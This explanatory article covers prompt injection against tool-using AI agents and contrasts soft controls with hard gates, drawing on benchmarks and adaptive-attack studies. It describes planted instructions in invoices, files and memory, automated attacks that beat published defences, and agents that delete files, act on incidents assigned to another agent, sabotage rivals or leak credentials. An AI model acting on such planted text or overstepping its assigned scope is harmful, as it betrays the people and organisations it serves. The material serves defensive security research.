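# Soft and hard controls on the actions of AI agents under adaptive attack

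## How an AI agent's text becomes an action, and how outsiders steer it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text. To let it send an email, query a database or move money, developers connect it to a harness, software that gives the model its input, reads its output, and runs a tool whenever the output contains a well-formed request for one. Such a request is called a tool call and consists of a tool name and arguments.

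Agents that can move money or send mail also read web pages, documents and messages from strangers, so anyone who can write something an agent will read may be able to steer what it does. Developers respond with soft controls, which try to influence the tool calls a model proposes, and hard controls, which decide outside the model whether a proposed call runs. How well either kind works depends a good deal on whether the attacker adapts the attack to the defence.

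### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a company's accounts department runs an assistant that reads invoices and pays them. It has three tools:

- `read_invoice(file)` returns the text of an invoice from the department's inbox.
- `find_supplier(name)` returns the account number that the company holds for a supplier on its list.
- `pay(account, amount, reference)` sends money from the company's bank account.

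A policy states which actions are allowed. The company's policy allows the assistant to pay only suppliers on the list, up to 5,000 euros per payment.

A clerk types a request to pay the latest invoice from a paper merchant. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the three tools and the clerk's request into one text, and passes it to the model. The model extends that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, producing a call to `read_invoice`. The harness parses the call, runs the function and appends the invoice to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and proposes a call to `find_supplier`. On the next pass it proposes a call to `pay`, with the merchant's account number and 1,240 euros as arguments.

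Nothing happens outside the computer until the harness runs `pay`, using the company's banking credential, which the model does not need to see. The bank receives a valid instruction from its customer and cannot tell whose words led to it. The harness then adds a line confirming the payment to the text, and the model writes a closing message to the clerk.

An outsider who controls the text of one invoice might want the assistant to pay 4,800 euros to an account that is not on the list. If the outsider is a listed supplier, they might want 9,000 euros instead. Both payments are violating actions, meaning that they would go against the company's intent if they took effect. The first breaks the rule about payees, and the second breaks the rule about amounts.

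### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in content an agent reads. Security researchers first encountered a direct form, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, which matters more for agents, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the system is likely to retrieve it. The researchers showed that such text could control whether and how a model called other software.

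*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a case similar to the accounts assistant. A user asks an agent to work through a vendor checklist. The document contains a comment, invisible to human readers, with instructions to email the vendors' bank details to an outside address. If the agent complies, the user sees only a completed checklist.

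A model can mistake text in its data for an instruction even when no attacker is involved. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a small open model as an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it for a summary. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked its reader to send a confirmation, and the model called the function that sends mail.

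An agent that pays invoices has to let their contents affect what it does, because an invoice contains the amount to pay and sometimes the payee. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a company preprint, points to a standard test task in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill file. The agent has to take the number from the file without following instructions in it.

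### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a similar problem. A website would insert a visitor's input into the text of a command written in SQL, a database language, and send the combined text to the database. A visitor who typed the right punctuation could end the intended command and begin another, which the database would then run. Parameterised queries solved this. The program first sends the command with a blank where the input will go. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the input, so the input can fill the blank but can't become part of the command.

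The cure for SQL injection depends on SQL having a grammar. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe in a company preprint, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, that a parser can tell code from data in a query, whereas natural language has no such division and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. A developer can put markers around the invoice, but the markers are more tokens in the same stream, and their effect depends on what the model learned about them in training.

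How poor is the separation in practice? Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure it. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short instruction unrelated to the task. Write *g*(*a*, *b*) for the distribution of a model's outputs when *a* stands in the instruction slot and *b* in the data slot. The separation score is then

sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

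where *D* measures how far apart two distributions are and E averages over many triples of task, data and probe. A model that treats the probe alike in both places scores zero. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they used a substitute. One probe asks what a group of crows is called, while the task is to judge the sentiment of a product review. If the word "murder" turns up in the answer, the model has answered the probe and not merely classified it. The empirical score looks at the cases where the tell-tale word appears with the probe among the instructions, and takes the share of them in which it disappears once the probe moves into the data. Over 9,160 such items no model they tested achieved high separation. Rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model either helped little or made the model less useful.

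Those were models of 2024 and earlier. More recent work has looked inside models for the cause. Harnesses label each stretch of text with a role, such as user or tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of four open models to detect which role the model assigns to each token. When text that sounded like a user appeared under the tool-output label, the classifiers still gave it a 76 to 88% probability of being user text. This probability also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% for the planted commands rated least likely to be user text to 70% for those rated most likely.

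In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) placed the same command after a request either to execute it or to summarize it. A simple classifier could tell the two cases apart from the internal states of two small open models, even when quotation marks suggested the wrong case. In one of the models, though, the distinction was readable at layers where altering it had no real effect on which tool the model chose. Ye and colleagues set label against style, while Yu and colleagues used an honest framing sentence in the user's own message. The two results are compatible, since a model may represent a command as data and still act on it.

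*ASIDE* (2025) modifies the model to build in a boundary between instructions and data, giving the two different numerical representations as they enter it. The modified models separate instructions from data better on the measure of Zverev and colleagues, but the separation is still a matter of degree.

Models do not obey every planted instruction. When Shaw tested gpt-5.6-terra, a frontier model, with no defence around it, one of 43 attacks succeeded. However, Shaw had not tailored those attacks to the model's defences, and does not treat a low success rate under such conditions as robustness. Nobody can point to a mechanism inside the model that rules out obeying a planted instruction.

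### Three measures

In a hypothetical test, the accounts assistant receives 100 tampered invoices, one per attempt, and 50 honest ones. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the violating action takes effect. The proposal rate is the share in which the model proposes the violating call, whether or not it runs. Task success, or utility, is the share of honest invoices that the assistant pays correctly. Here are invented results for three versions of the assistant.

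| Version | Proposal rate | Attack success rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| B | 3 of 100 (3%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| C | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

Versions A and B look identical in the last two columns, but they stopped payments in different ways. In A, the invoice led the model to attempt the payment 40 times, and something downstream blocked 37 of those calls. In B, nothing downstream blocked any calls, so the company depended entirely on the model not to attempt the payment. Version C is completely secure, but only because it makes no payments, including legitimate ones.

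Gaps as wide as A's occur in experiments. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran two small open models behind a checking program, with 156 attack episodes for each model. One model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes, and the program let it through in 1.3%. For the other model, the figures were 84% and 7.7%. A smaller gap can appear without any defence. Yin (2026), in the lone-author preprint *The Same Zero*, found that an undefended model proposed a high-risk tool in 49.2% of attack cases, while the action took effect in 33.3%. Yin's count of proposals included calls with empty arguments, which could not have had any effect.

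These rates are easy to get wrong. The accounts assistant uses `pay` both for honest work and when it follows an attack, so a scorer that counts every use of `pay` on a tampered invoice as a successful attack will do so even when the assistant ignored the planted text and paid the right supplier the right sum. Shaw found an attack success rate of 21.7% when scoring 258 recorded attack runs by tool name, and 1.2% when scoring the same runs by the arguments of the call. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of 43 planted texts also never reached the agent, but each was still counted as an attack that the agent had either withstood or failed to withstand.

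### AgentDojo

Many of the published figures on agent security come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces with working tools, and each workplace has two kinds of task. The 97 user tasks are ordinary requests. The injection tasks are attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace yields 629 security cases.

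| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The banking suite is closest to the accounts assistant, and it includes the bill-paying task that *NOMOS* discusses. In each case the benchmark puts the attack text where an outsider's words would naturally appear, such as in a file or an email. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated workplace to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report utility with and without attacks. Utility under attack counts only cases where the agent finishes the user's task with no harmful side effect.

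Their 2024 scores are out of date, but one pattern in them still helps in interpreting attack success rates. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models followed the attacker's instructions but failed to complete the task. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a model's incompetence.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, including ones written against a particular defence. Its size has also changed, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. Results from different papers may therefore be based on different cases.

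### What the attacker can and cannot do

People who disagree about whether a defence works are often assuming different attackers. Narisetty and colleagues make assumptions that are now common in this literature. The attacker controls the content of at least one source that the agent reads, may know the whole design including the defence, and can try again after a failure. The attacker does not control the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the software that enforces the rules. Aljumaily and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not control the policy or the tools' own code.

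For the accounts assistant, the outsider can write anything in one invoice, may have read the policy, and can send a revised invoice next month if this one fails. The outsider cannot edit the supplier list, change the harness or steal the banking credential. The clerk's request is treated as trustworthy, which is a simplification, because a clerk can paste in text from a stranger's email without checking it.

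Some tests assume a harsher case. Aljumaily and colleagues, for example, include a fully compromised model that always proposes what the attacker wants. David C advises system designers to be similarly pessimistic and assume that an injection could, at worst, do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the accounts assistant, the worst case would be a stranger calling `pay` directly.

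## What makes a control soft or hard

The worst case, in which a stranger can call `pay` directly, gives a quick way to sort the controls around the accounts assistant. A control is soft if an action that the company forbids could still take effect when an attacker chooses every character of the model's output. It is hard if the action fails whatever the model writes.

Suppose a company puts "pay only suppliers on the list" in the system prompt. An attacker who chooses the model's output can write a call to `pay` with their own account number, and the harness will run it and send the money. The instruction doesn't prevent this because it can only influence the model's choice of output, which the attacker now controls. Suppose the harness also looks up the account number in the supplier list before it runs `pay`, and refuses the call if the number is missing. Then the attacker's account receives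 nothing, whatever output the attacker writes.

A control counts as hard mediation if it has three properties. It must sit outside the model, between the call and its effect. It must decide based on facts that clever wording can't change, such as whether an account number is on a list, and not on a model's judgement or on recognising text that looks bad. And its decision must be binding, so that a refusal stops the call. The component that performs hard mediation is called a gate, or a reference monitor in the security literature.

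In the question, "the model" means every model that the control consults. If a second model checks the first one's calls, the attacker chooses the second model's output as well. This is a pessimistic assumption, but the second model reads at least the call that the attacker has influenced, and nobody can rule out that it will be fooled. A control is also hard only relative to a particular rule. The supplier lookup is hard for the rule about payees but does not enforce the rule about amounts, so a listed supplier who asks for 9,000 euros will get it.

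### Other names for the distinction

Writers on agent security use several pairs of terms for this distinction, and the pairs divide controls differently. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a framework from IBM Research, also uses the terms soft and hard enforcement, but to distinguish mechanisms that behave randomly from deterministic ones. It treats the place of enforcement and the precision of the policy as two further dimensions.

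The framework uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for asking a model, in its prompt or through examples, to follow a rule. Baracaldo's example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The method is popular because people can use it for any rule they can put into words. A developer who puts a rule in a prompt may feel that the system now enforces it.

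Other pairs of terms each describe only one of the three properties. Narisetty and colleagues use "out-of-band" for defences that work outside the text the model reads. The term describes location, so a classifier that runs beside the agent can be out-of-band and still soft. "Advisory" and "enforced" describe whether a verdict is binding. When a paper calls its defence external, deterministic or enforced, the reader still has to check the other two properties.

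### Where common controls fall

| Control | Where it acts | What decides the outcome | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | Model's input | Whether the model complies | Soft |
| Written policy supplied with the task | Model's input | How the model reads and applies it | Soft |
| Training to rank instructions by source | Model's weights | Learned tendencies | Soft |
| Classifier that screens incoming text | Before the model | Whether it recognises the attack | Soft |
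| Allowlist in the prompt | Model's input | Whether the model complies | Soft |
| Allowlist that the harness checks at each call | Between call and tool | Comparison with the list | Hard for what the list covers |
| Sandbox | Around the tool's process | Which files, programs and addresses the process may reach | Hard for those resources |
| Scoped credential | At the service that receives the call | What the credential permits | Hard outside its scope |

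The allowlist appears twice because the same list can be a request or a barrier, depending on which software reads it.

Training can make a model considerably more resistant to attack than a prompt can. Baracaldo compares a model to a doughnut whose hole is its security gap. Training shrinks the hole and a prompt leaves it unchanged, but no method has yet closed it. An attacker who chooses the model's output does not need to exploit this gap.

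A scoped credential moves the check to the system that carries out the action. If the bank issued the company a credential that allowed only payments of up to 5,000 euros to listed payees, the bank would refuse any other payment, even if a faulty harness let it through. In practice such scopes tend to be wide. Kanchi (2026) points out in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that organisations grant permissions per role and change them slowly, but assign tasks by the hour. A credential does not block an action that is within its scope but that nobody assigned to the agent.

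Some rules are too vague for hard enforcement. Code can check an account number against a list, but no such check can determine whether an invoice "looks odd" or a chatbot is flattering its user. Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement wherever a rule is precise enough, and accepts soft enforcement of vague rules as the best anyone can do.

### Warnings that stop nothing

Many agent programs have a model criticise its own plan before it acts. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, a single-author preprint, Wang (2026) inspected five frameworks that work roughly like this and found that all five treat the criticism as advice, logging the warning and carrying on. Wang then kept the auditor (the model step that raises the warnings) fixed and changed only what the program did with them. Attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time when the program logged the warnings and 10.8% of the time when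 any warning aborted the run.

These attacks were harsh because Wang wrote the malicious step directly into the agent's plan and restored it after every revision. Attacks through tool outputs, the route open to someone who sends an invoice, succeeded in 1.8% of runs even when the program ignored the warnings.

Wang explains the drop with two probabilities: *p*<sub>d</sub>, that the auditor flags an attack, and *p*<sub>e</sub>, that the program then halts. The paper claims that the attack success rate cannot fall below 1 − *p*<sub>d</sub>*p*<sub>e</sub>. Its own data break this bound, which predicts a rate near 100% when *p*<sub>e</sub> is zero, because some attacks fail without anyone stopping them. A repair is easy. Let *s* be the share of attacks that succeed when nothing halts the run. If the auditor does equally well on all attacks, the rate should be about

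*s*(1 − *p*<sub>d</sub>*p*<sub>e</sub>).

Wang's figures imply a *p*<sub>d</sub> of about 0.71. If *s* is 48.3% and the program always halts on a flag, the formula gives 14%, close to the 10.8% Wang observed. Wang's main point still holds after the correction, because a better auditor changes nothing when *p*<sub>e</sub> is zero.

Making the warnings binding did not make the control hard, because a model still produced them. In a larger run of 200 tasks, the success rate for Grok-4.3 stayed at 31.7% with the abort switched on, because the program could not parse the flags.

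The warning can also come from the agent itself, as a remark that something seems forged. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), another single-author preprint, tested whether models that make such a remark still attempt the action. Ten hosted models each played a file-management assistant with a tool for deleting files. The assistant's memory contained a record that invoked a made-up authority and ordered a deletion. In 3,000 trials, the model had an instruction to examine what it had been given before acting. The models called the deletion tool in 509 of these trials, and in 25 of those 509, two judge models agreed that the same response had described the claim as forged or unverifiable. Leong's harness logged the calls without running them, so they are proposals in the sense used earlier.

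The 25 cases are about 5% of the calls, so models in this test rarely wrote "this is forged" and deleted the files anyway. The cases contain only 12 distinct texts and come from two models, Gemini-2.5-Pro (18) and GPT-4.1-nano (7). Leong has withdrawn a result from the first version of the paper, which reported that GPT-4.1-mini both expressed doubt and deleted the files in almost every trial. The keyword search behind that result had counted denials, such as a remark that nothing indicated a fabricated claim, as suspicion.

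When instructed to reflect, seven of the ten models voiced doubt in every one of their 300 trials and never called the tool. GPT-5.4 was one of them, though it had called the tool in all 150 trials without that instruction. Reflection can evidently be an effective soft control, but its effect depended on the wording. GPT-4.1-mini called the tool in 6 of 150 trials under one version of the instruction, and in all 150 under a longer version that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request. Some of the suspicion was also indiscriminate, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 cast doubt on a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials. Without the reflection instruction, all ten models deleted files in at least 71 of 150 trials when a record contained a casual request from a colleague that gave a reason and claimed no authority.

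No software acted on the model's doubt in any of these trials. When the files were safe, it was because the model had declined to propose the call. An attacker who chose the model's output could include both the doubt and the call.

### Deterministic code that recognises text

Baracaldo counts a list of forbidden words as hard enforcement. A filter that checks tool calls against such a list is ordinary code outside the model, always gives the same result for the same call, and prevents any call containing a listed word from running.

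Whether a deterministic text filter is a hard control depends on the rule it is meant to enforce. If the company wants certain words never to appear in the agent's output, a filter that blocks those words enforces the rule. If the company wants no payments to strangers and the filter looks for phrases typical of fraud, an attacker who controls the output will use other phrases. The filter always gives the same result for the same text, but that doesn't help if checking the text doesn't enforce the rule.

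In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) ran 340 attacks on an agent that repairs software and compared defences including AgentSpec, which matches each command against hand-written patterns. Against AgentSpec, 28.8% of the attacks succeeded overall, but 89.4% succeeded when the harmful action was hidden inside a tool whose call looked harmless. AgentSpec stopped many of the other attacks with a rule that refused every use of Python, and its rules made about a quarter of legitimate tool calls fail.

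Leong's preprint reports a test of a gate that confines deletions to one folder. The gate stopped all 83 attempts to delete something outside the folder, including 34 that a check on the path's text would have let through because the path looked as if it lay inside.

### A model in the gate's position

Joos and Pradel's own defence, AgentBouncer, is the most instructive borderline case because it fully has two of the three properties. A program opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network by making a system call, which is a request to the operating system. AgentBouncer holds each of these requests before the system carries it out. It first looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then checks a fixed list of 60 kinds of permitted access, then looks for a broader permission granted earlier in the run. If none of these settles the request, a language model called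 the arbiter uses the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason to judge whether the request is necessary and safe. If the arbiter rejects the request, it fails.

Of the 340 attacks, 99.4% succeeded with no defence and 10.6% succeeded with AgentBouncer. A classifier that screened only the initial prompt left the rate at 84.1%, partly because half of the attacks put no malicious instruction there. Much of AgentBouncer's advantage comes from its position at the system-call level. A tool that claims to validate a file and quietly deletes another looks harmless in the agent's transcript, but it can't delete anything without a system call.

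AgentBouncer is still soft by the question that opened this section, because an attacker who could choose the arbiter's output would choose "allow". This holds even though the arbiter decided only about 8 of some 28,000 requests per attack-free task, because the fixed rules could not settle those few. Attackers can also reach the arbiter in practice, since planted text can influence everything it reads about the task. The two types of attack that put text into the task description succeeded in 14.1% of cases, against 7.1% for the other two, although Joos and Pradel attribute the successes mostly to actions that were not clearly harmful.

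Joos and Pradel also removed the arbiter and refused every request outside the fixed list. That version is a gate, and it blocked every attack. It also cut the agent's success on honest tasks from 72.9% to 8.2%, because the agent could no longer write its changes to disk. The arbiter is there because nobody can list in advance every file an open-ended repair job will need. Paying invoices is a narrower job, and the company can list its suppliers.

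### Two kinds of zero

Kanchi's study shows that a model in the gate's position can match a gate's score exactly. Two copies of a model each handled one security incident in a shared queue. Their technical permissions let either copy act on the other's incident, but written instructions assigned each copy only its own. Kanchi counted an episode as a crossing if either copy changed the other's incident. With no defence, three models crossed in 3, 27 and 24 of 40 episodes.

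Kanchi then tried two defences. One was a deterministic monitor that blocked any action on a resource not assigned to the caller. The other was a smaller model that was given the caller, the call and the assignment, and allowed or denied the call before it ran. With either defence, crossings fell to 0 of 40 for every model.

The monitor was certain to score zero crossings, whatever the agents output, because it refuses exactly what Kanchi's scorer counts as a crossing. Kanchi therefore treats that result as a check that the software works. The judge's zero was observed over 40 episodes per model. It is impressive because the judge also blocked no legitimate calls, under a definition that Kanchi had fixed in advance. But zero in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The agents were also pursuing ordinary goals under competitive pressure, with no outsider planting text and nobody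 shaping calls to get past the judge.

### A policy that a model wrote

In some systems, deterministic code enforces rules that a model wrote. In Conseca, which Baracaldo describes, a language model writes a policy for each context and ordinary code enforces it. This raises the question of how hard such a control is.

If the model writes the policy after reading the invoice, an attacker who chooses the model's output chooses the policy, and the code will enforce it even if it says "pay anyone". If the model writes the policy from the clerk's request alone, before it reads anyone else's text, the attacker has no obvious way to influence it. Under a strict reading of the opening question, the attacker chooses that output too, so the control is still soft. A company might reasonably assume that nobody can subvert a model that has read only the clerk's words. On that assumption, the code is hard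 with respect to the policy as written. Whether the policy matches what the company wants still depends on the model's judgement.

In *Subjects, Not Authors*, a paper about data shared between firms, Lee and Lee (2026) argue that an agent may draft a policy but should never perform the act that makes it binding. In their design, a person approves the draft, and the publishing interface accepts nothing without that approval. They take this precaution because the drafting agent reads column names and sample values that a hostile party could have written. Of 90 single edits to a sample agreement, 75 changed what it permitted or required. Six of the 75 changed only a field's sensitivity label, not the policy text, and a program that compared the old and new policies flagged none of them.

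### A person who approves

Human approval moves the decision to a person, whom the attacker can't control directly. Suppose that every payment waits until a clerk clicks a button. Even if the attacker chose the model's output, the rule "no payment without a click" would still hold, so the button is a hard control for that rule. The button is only a soft control for the rule "no payment to an unlisted account", because that rule depends on the clerk noticing that the account isn't listed.

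The control therefore depends heavily on what the clerk sees. A screen that shows the account and sum from the call itself gives the clerk the facts, but showing the model's summary of the payment gives the attacker a second chance to write something persuasive. Lee and Lee list a related threat, in which the reviewer sees one text and the machine processes another. They treat approvers as honest people with limited attention, which seems right, since people do tire of approving things.

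### Tools that the model cannot see

A developer can also leave a forbidden tool out of the list that the model receives. In *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, on the blog of the authorisation vendor Cerbos, Baran (2026) regards this as useful but not as enforcement, because hiding a tool shapes what the model will consider, and denying a tool is a different security property. An attacker who could choose the model's output could name the hidden tool, so hiding it is a soft control if the harness would still run it.

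Leaving an action out of the prompt's list of options can still be a powerful soft control. In another of Kanchi's experiments, two agents competed to finish software releases, and each had a tool that could sabotage the other's release. When the prompt did not list sabotage as an option, no model used it in any of twelve conditions with 52 episodes each, although the tool stayed callable. One model returned empty text in about three in ten calls in two of those conditions, so its zeros there are weaker evidence. When the prompt listed sabotage and stated its benefit, and the agents' rewards depended on beating each other, the three models used it in 18, 52 and 48 of 52 episodes.

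*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) combines hiding tools from an agent with checking the agent's calls. It concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. A program between the agent and the tools looks up the agent's role and returns only the tools that the role may use. The arrangement is a gate because the program checks the role again on each call, so a call to a hidden tool fails.

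Lee and Lee mislabel one of the conditions in Uppala's experiment. They quote the rates of unauthorised calls as 48.5 to 68.5% "under prompt-only control", 4.0 to 37.0% with an allowlist in the prompt, and 0% with filtering outside the model. But the 48.5 to 68.5% rates come from a condition in which the model had every tool and no guidance about which ones it could use.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtering outside the model |
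|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The mistake probably began with Uppala's abstract, which states that models picked unauthorised tools in 48 to 68% of cases even when told not to. According to the results, the models in those cases had not been told which tools were off limits, so a model that picked a refund tool for a refund request broke no rule it knew of. The fair figure for control by prompt alone is 4.0 to 37.0%.

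Uppala measured those rates on 200 handwritten tasks, each designed so that a forbidden tool suited the request best. In one, someone claiming to be the finance chief tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools and had to call one. In a separate run where it could choose not to call any, Haiku made no call on 99 of 100 requests that its authorised tools couldn't satisfy. The requests were different, but the result suggests that forcing a call accounts for a good part of Haiku's 11.5%. Uppala also scored the tool the model selected without running it, so these are proposal rates. The zeros in the last column are guaranteed by the setup, because the model could choose only from permitted tools.

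Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, an April 2026 post that introduces the company's own gate, reports policy violations in 26.67% of cases in an internal test with 60 prompts, where the only safety control was instructions in the prompt.

Filtering the tool list controls which tools an agent can use, but not what passes through them. When Lee and Lee filtered the list, 54 of 219 adversarial trials still leaked data, compared with 56 with a prompt alone. They then added code that removes protected fields from a tool's response before the model receives it. Those fields reached the model in none of 105 cases, compared with all 105 when the only protection was an instruction in the prompt. Protected values outside those fields still got through in all seven cases.

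## Why fixed tests overstate soft controls

Researchers usually measure a soft control with a fixed test. They choose the attacks beforehand, or at least without tailoring them to the control, then run them all and report the share that succeed. Shaw's 43 attacks were a fixed test. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they let a developer compare versions of a product. But an attacker has no reason to use a typical attack from a collection if a better one is available.

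### The average attack and the best attack

Suppose the accounts department tests its assistant on a few hundred tampered invoices. For any invoice text *a*, let *s*(*a*) be the probability that the assistant pays the attacker after reading it. A fixed test draws texts from some distribution *D* and estimates the average,

E<sub>*a*~*D*</sub>[*s*(*a*)].

The company's security depends on a different quantity,

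max<sub>*a*∈*A*</sub> *s*(*a*),

where *A* is the set of texts that an attacker could find with the effort they are willing to spend. If *A* includes the tested texts, the maximum is at least as large as the average, and drawing more texts from *D* does nothing to close the gap. For a soft control the gap can be very wide, because *s*(*a*) depends on wording and the attacker chooses the wording.

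If no attack succeeds in AgentDojo's 629 security cases, and the cases are independent, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below roughly 0.5%. With a true success rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)<sup>629</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.48%. This bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as the ones tested. Independence is also a generous assumption, because the cases draw on just 27 attackers' goals. If the outcome depended entirely on the goal, the test would amount to 27 cases, and the bound would be about 10%.

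Suppose one phrasing in a thousand always makes the assistant pay, and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.1%. A test of 629 random phrasings has about a 53% chance of including none that work, which would give a measured success rate of zero. An attacker who finds a working phrasing can put it in every invoice.

Some single texts have very high success rates. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving the coding agent Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 repetitions, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The prompt came from the user rather than from a file or web page, so a benchmark of indirect injections would not have included anything like it.

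### What the attacker knows, sees and can spend

An adaptive attacker revises an attack based on the defence's design or responses. The attacker's strength depends on their knowledge of the defence, the feedback they get from it and their budget. Tests called adaptive can differ greatly in all three.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much an attack improves when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON, one of the defences they attacked, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the model makes any of the same tool calls again, MELON treats the outputs as containing a planted instruction. An automated search that had no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases. When the search was given full details of the MELON paper and code, it succeeded in 95%.

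An attacker may see only the system's final output. Others also see the numerical scores that the model gives to possible outputs, or have the weights and can calculate which small changes to a text bring the attack closer to success. When Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors, their search received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it could distinguish attempts that nearly succeeded from those that were far off.

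They set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, as is usual in security research. A cipher can reasonably rely on such a limit, because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. They don't accept the same reliance from a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could defeat in a day.

Adaptive tests may be too harsh. Anthropic argues in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a report on its own tests of the model, that real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking and that every further attempt makes detection more likely. An outsider who sends invoices to a company, for example, doesn't see confidence scores.

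An attacker can practise on systems other than the target. If a company built its assistant on a model that anyone can rent, an outsider can build a similar assistant, try thousands of malicious invoices on it and send the company only the best one. This works only if the attack carries over from one system to the other. Many attacks do, and the security firm Gray Swan has built benchmarks from attacks that worked on several models.

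### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored the system's responses, and used the best candidates to propose the next batch.

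The researchers implemented the loop in several ways. A gradient attack used the model's internals to choose changes to the attack text. A reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for those that scored well. A genetic search had a language model vary the most successful texts so far. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work and manually checked the successful attacks to rule out flaws in the scoring.

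| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO (jailbreaks) | 96–98% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tried |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
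| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76–95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tried |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting, which uses markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the reported attack success rate on the same benchmark was 2%.

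The training results match earlier findings in image recognition, where classifiers trained on fixed sets of manipulated images learned to resist those manipulations but not new ones. Meaningful robustness came only from training that searched for new attacks at every step, and it protected only against the kinds of attack included in the search. With detectors, the problem is that many of the texts that got past them looked harmless, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also reject many ordinary messages.

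The word "adaptive" in a paper's abstract is not enough reason to trust a defense. Data Sentinel's developers trained it with adaptive attackers in mind. They reported that it missed almost nothing, even under a standard gradient attack and attacks they called adaptive, but the reinforcement-learning attack bypassed it every time.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in every case. They produced 265 working attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. An automated search that fails to find an attack is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

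The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed between them. StruQ's test, for instance, checked whether the model printed a chosen phrase. The results for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MetaSecAlign and MELON are the most relevant to the accounts assistant, because those attacks aimed at tool calls. The figures also don't measure how many careless attacks a defence stops, and Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping those.

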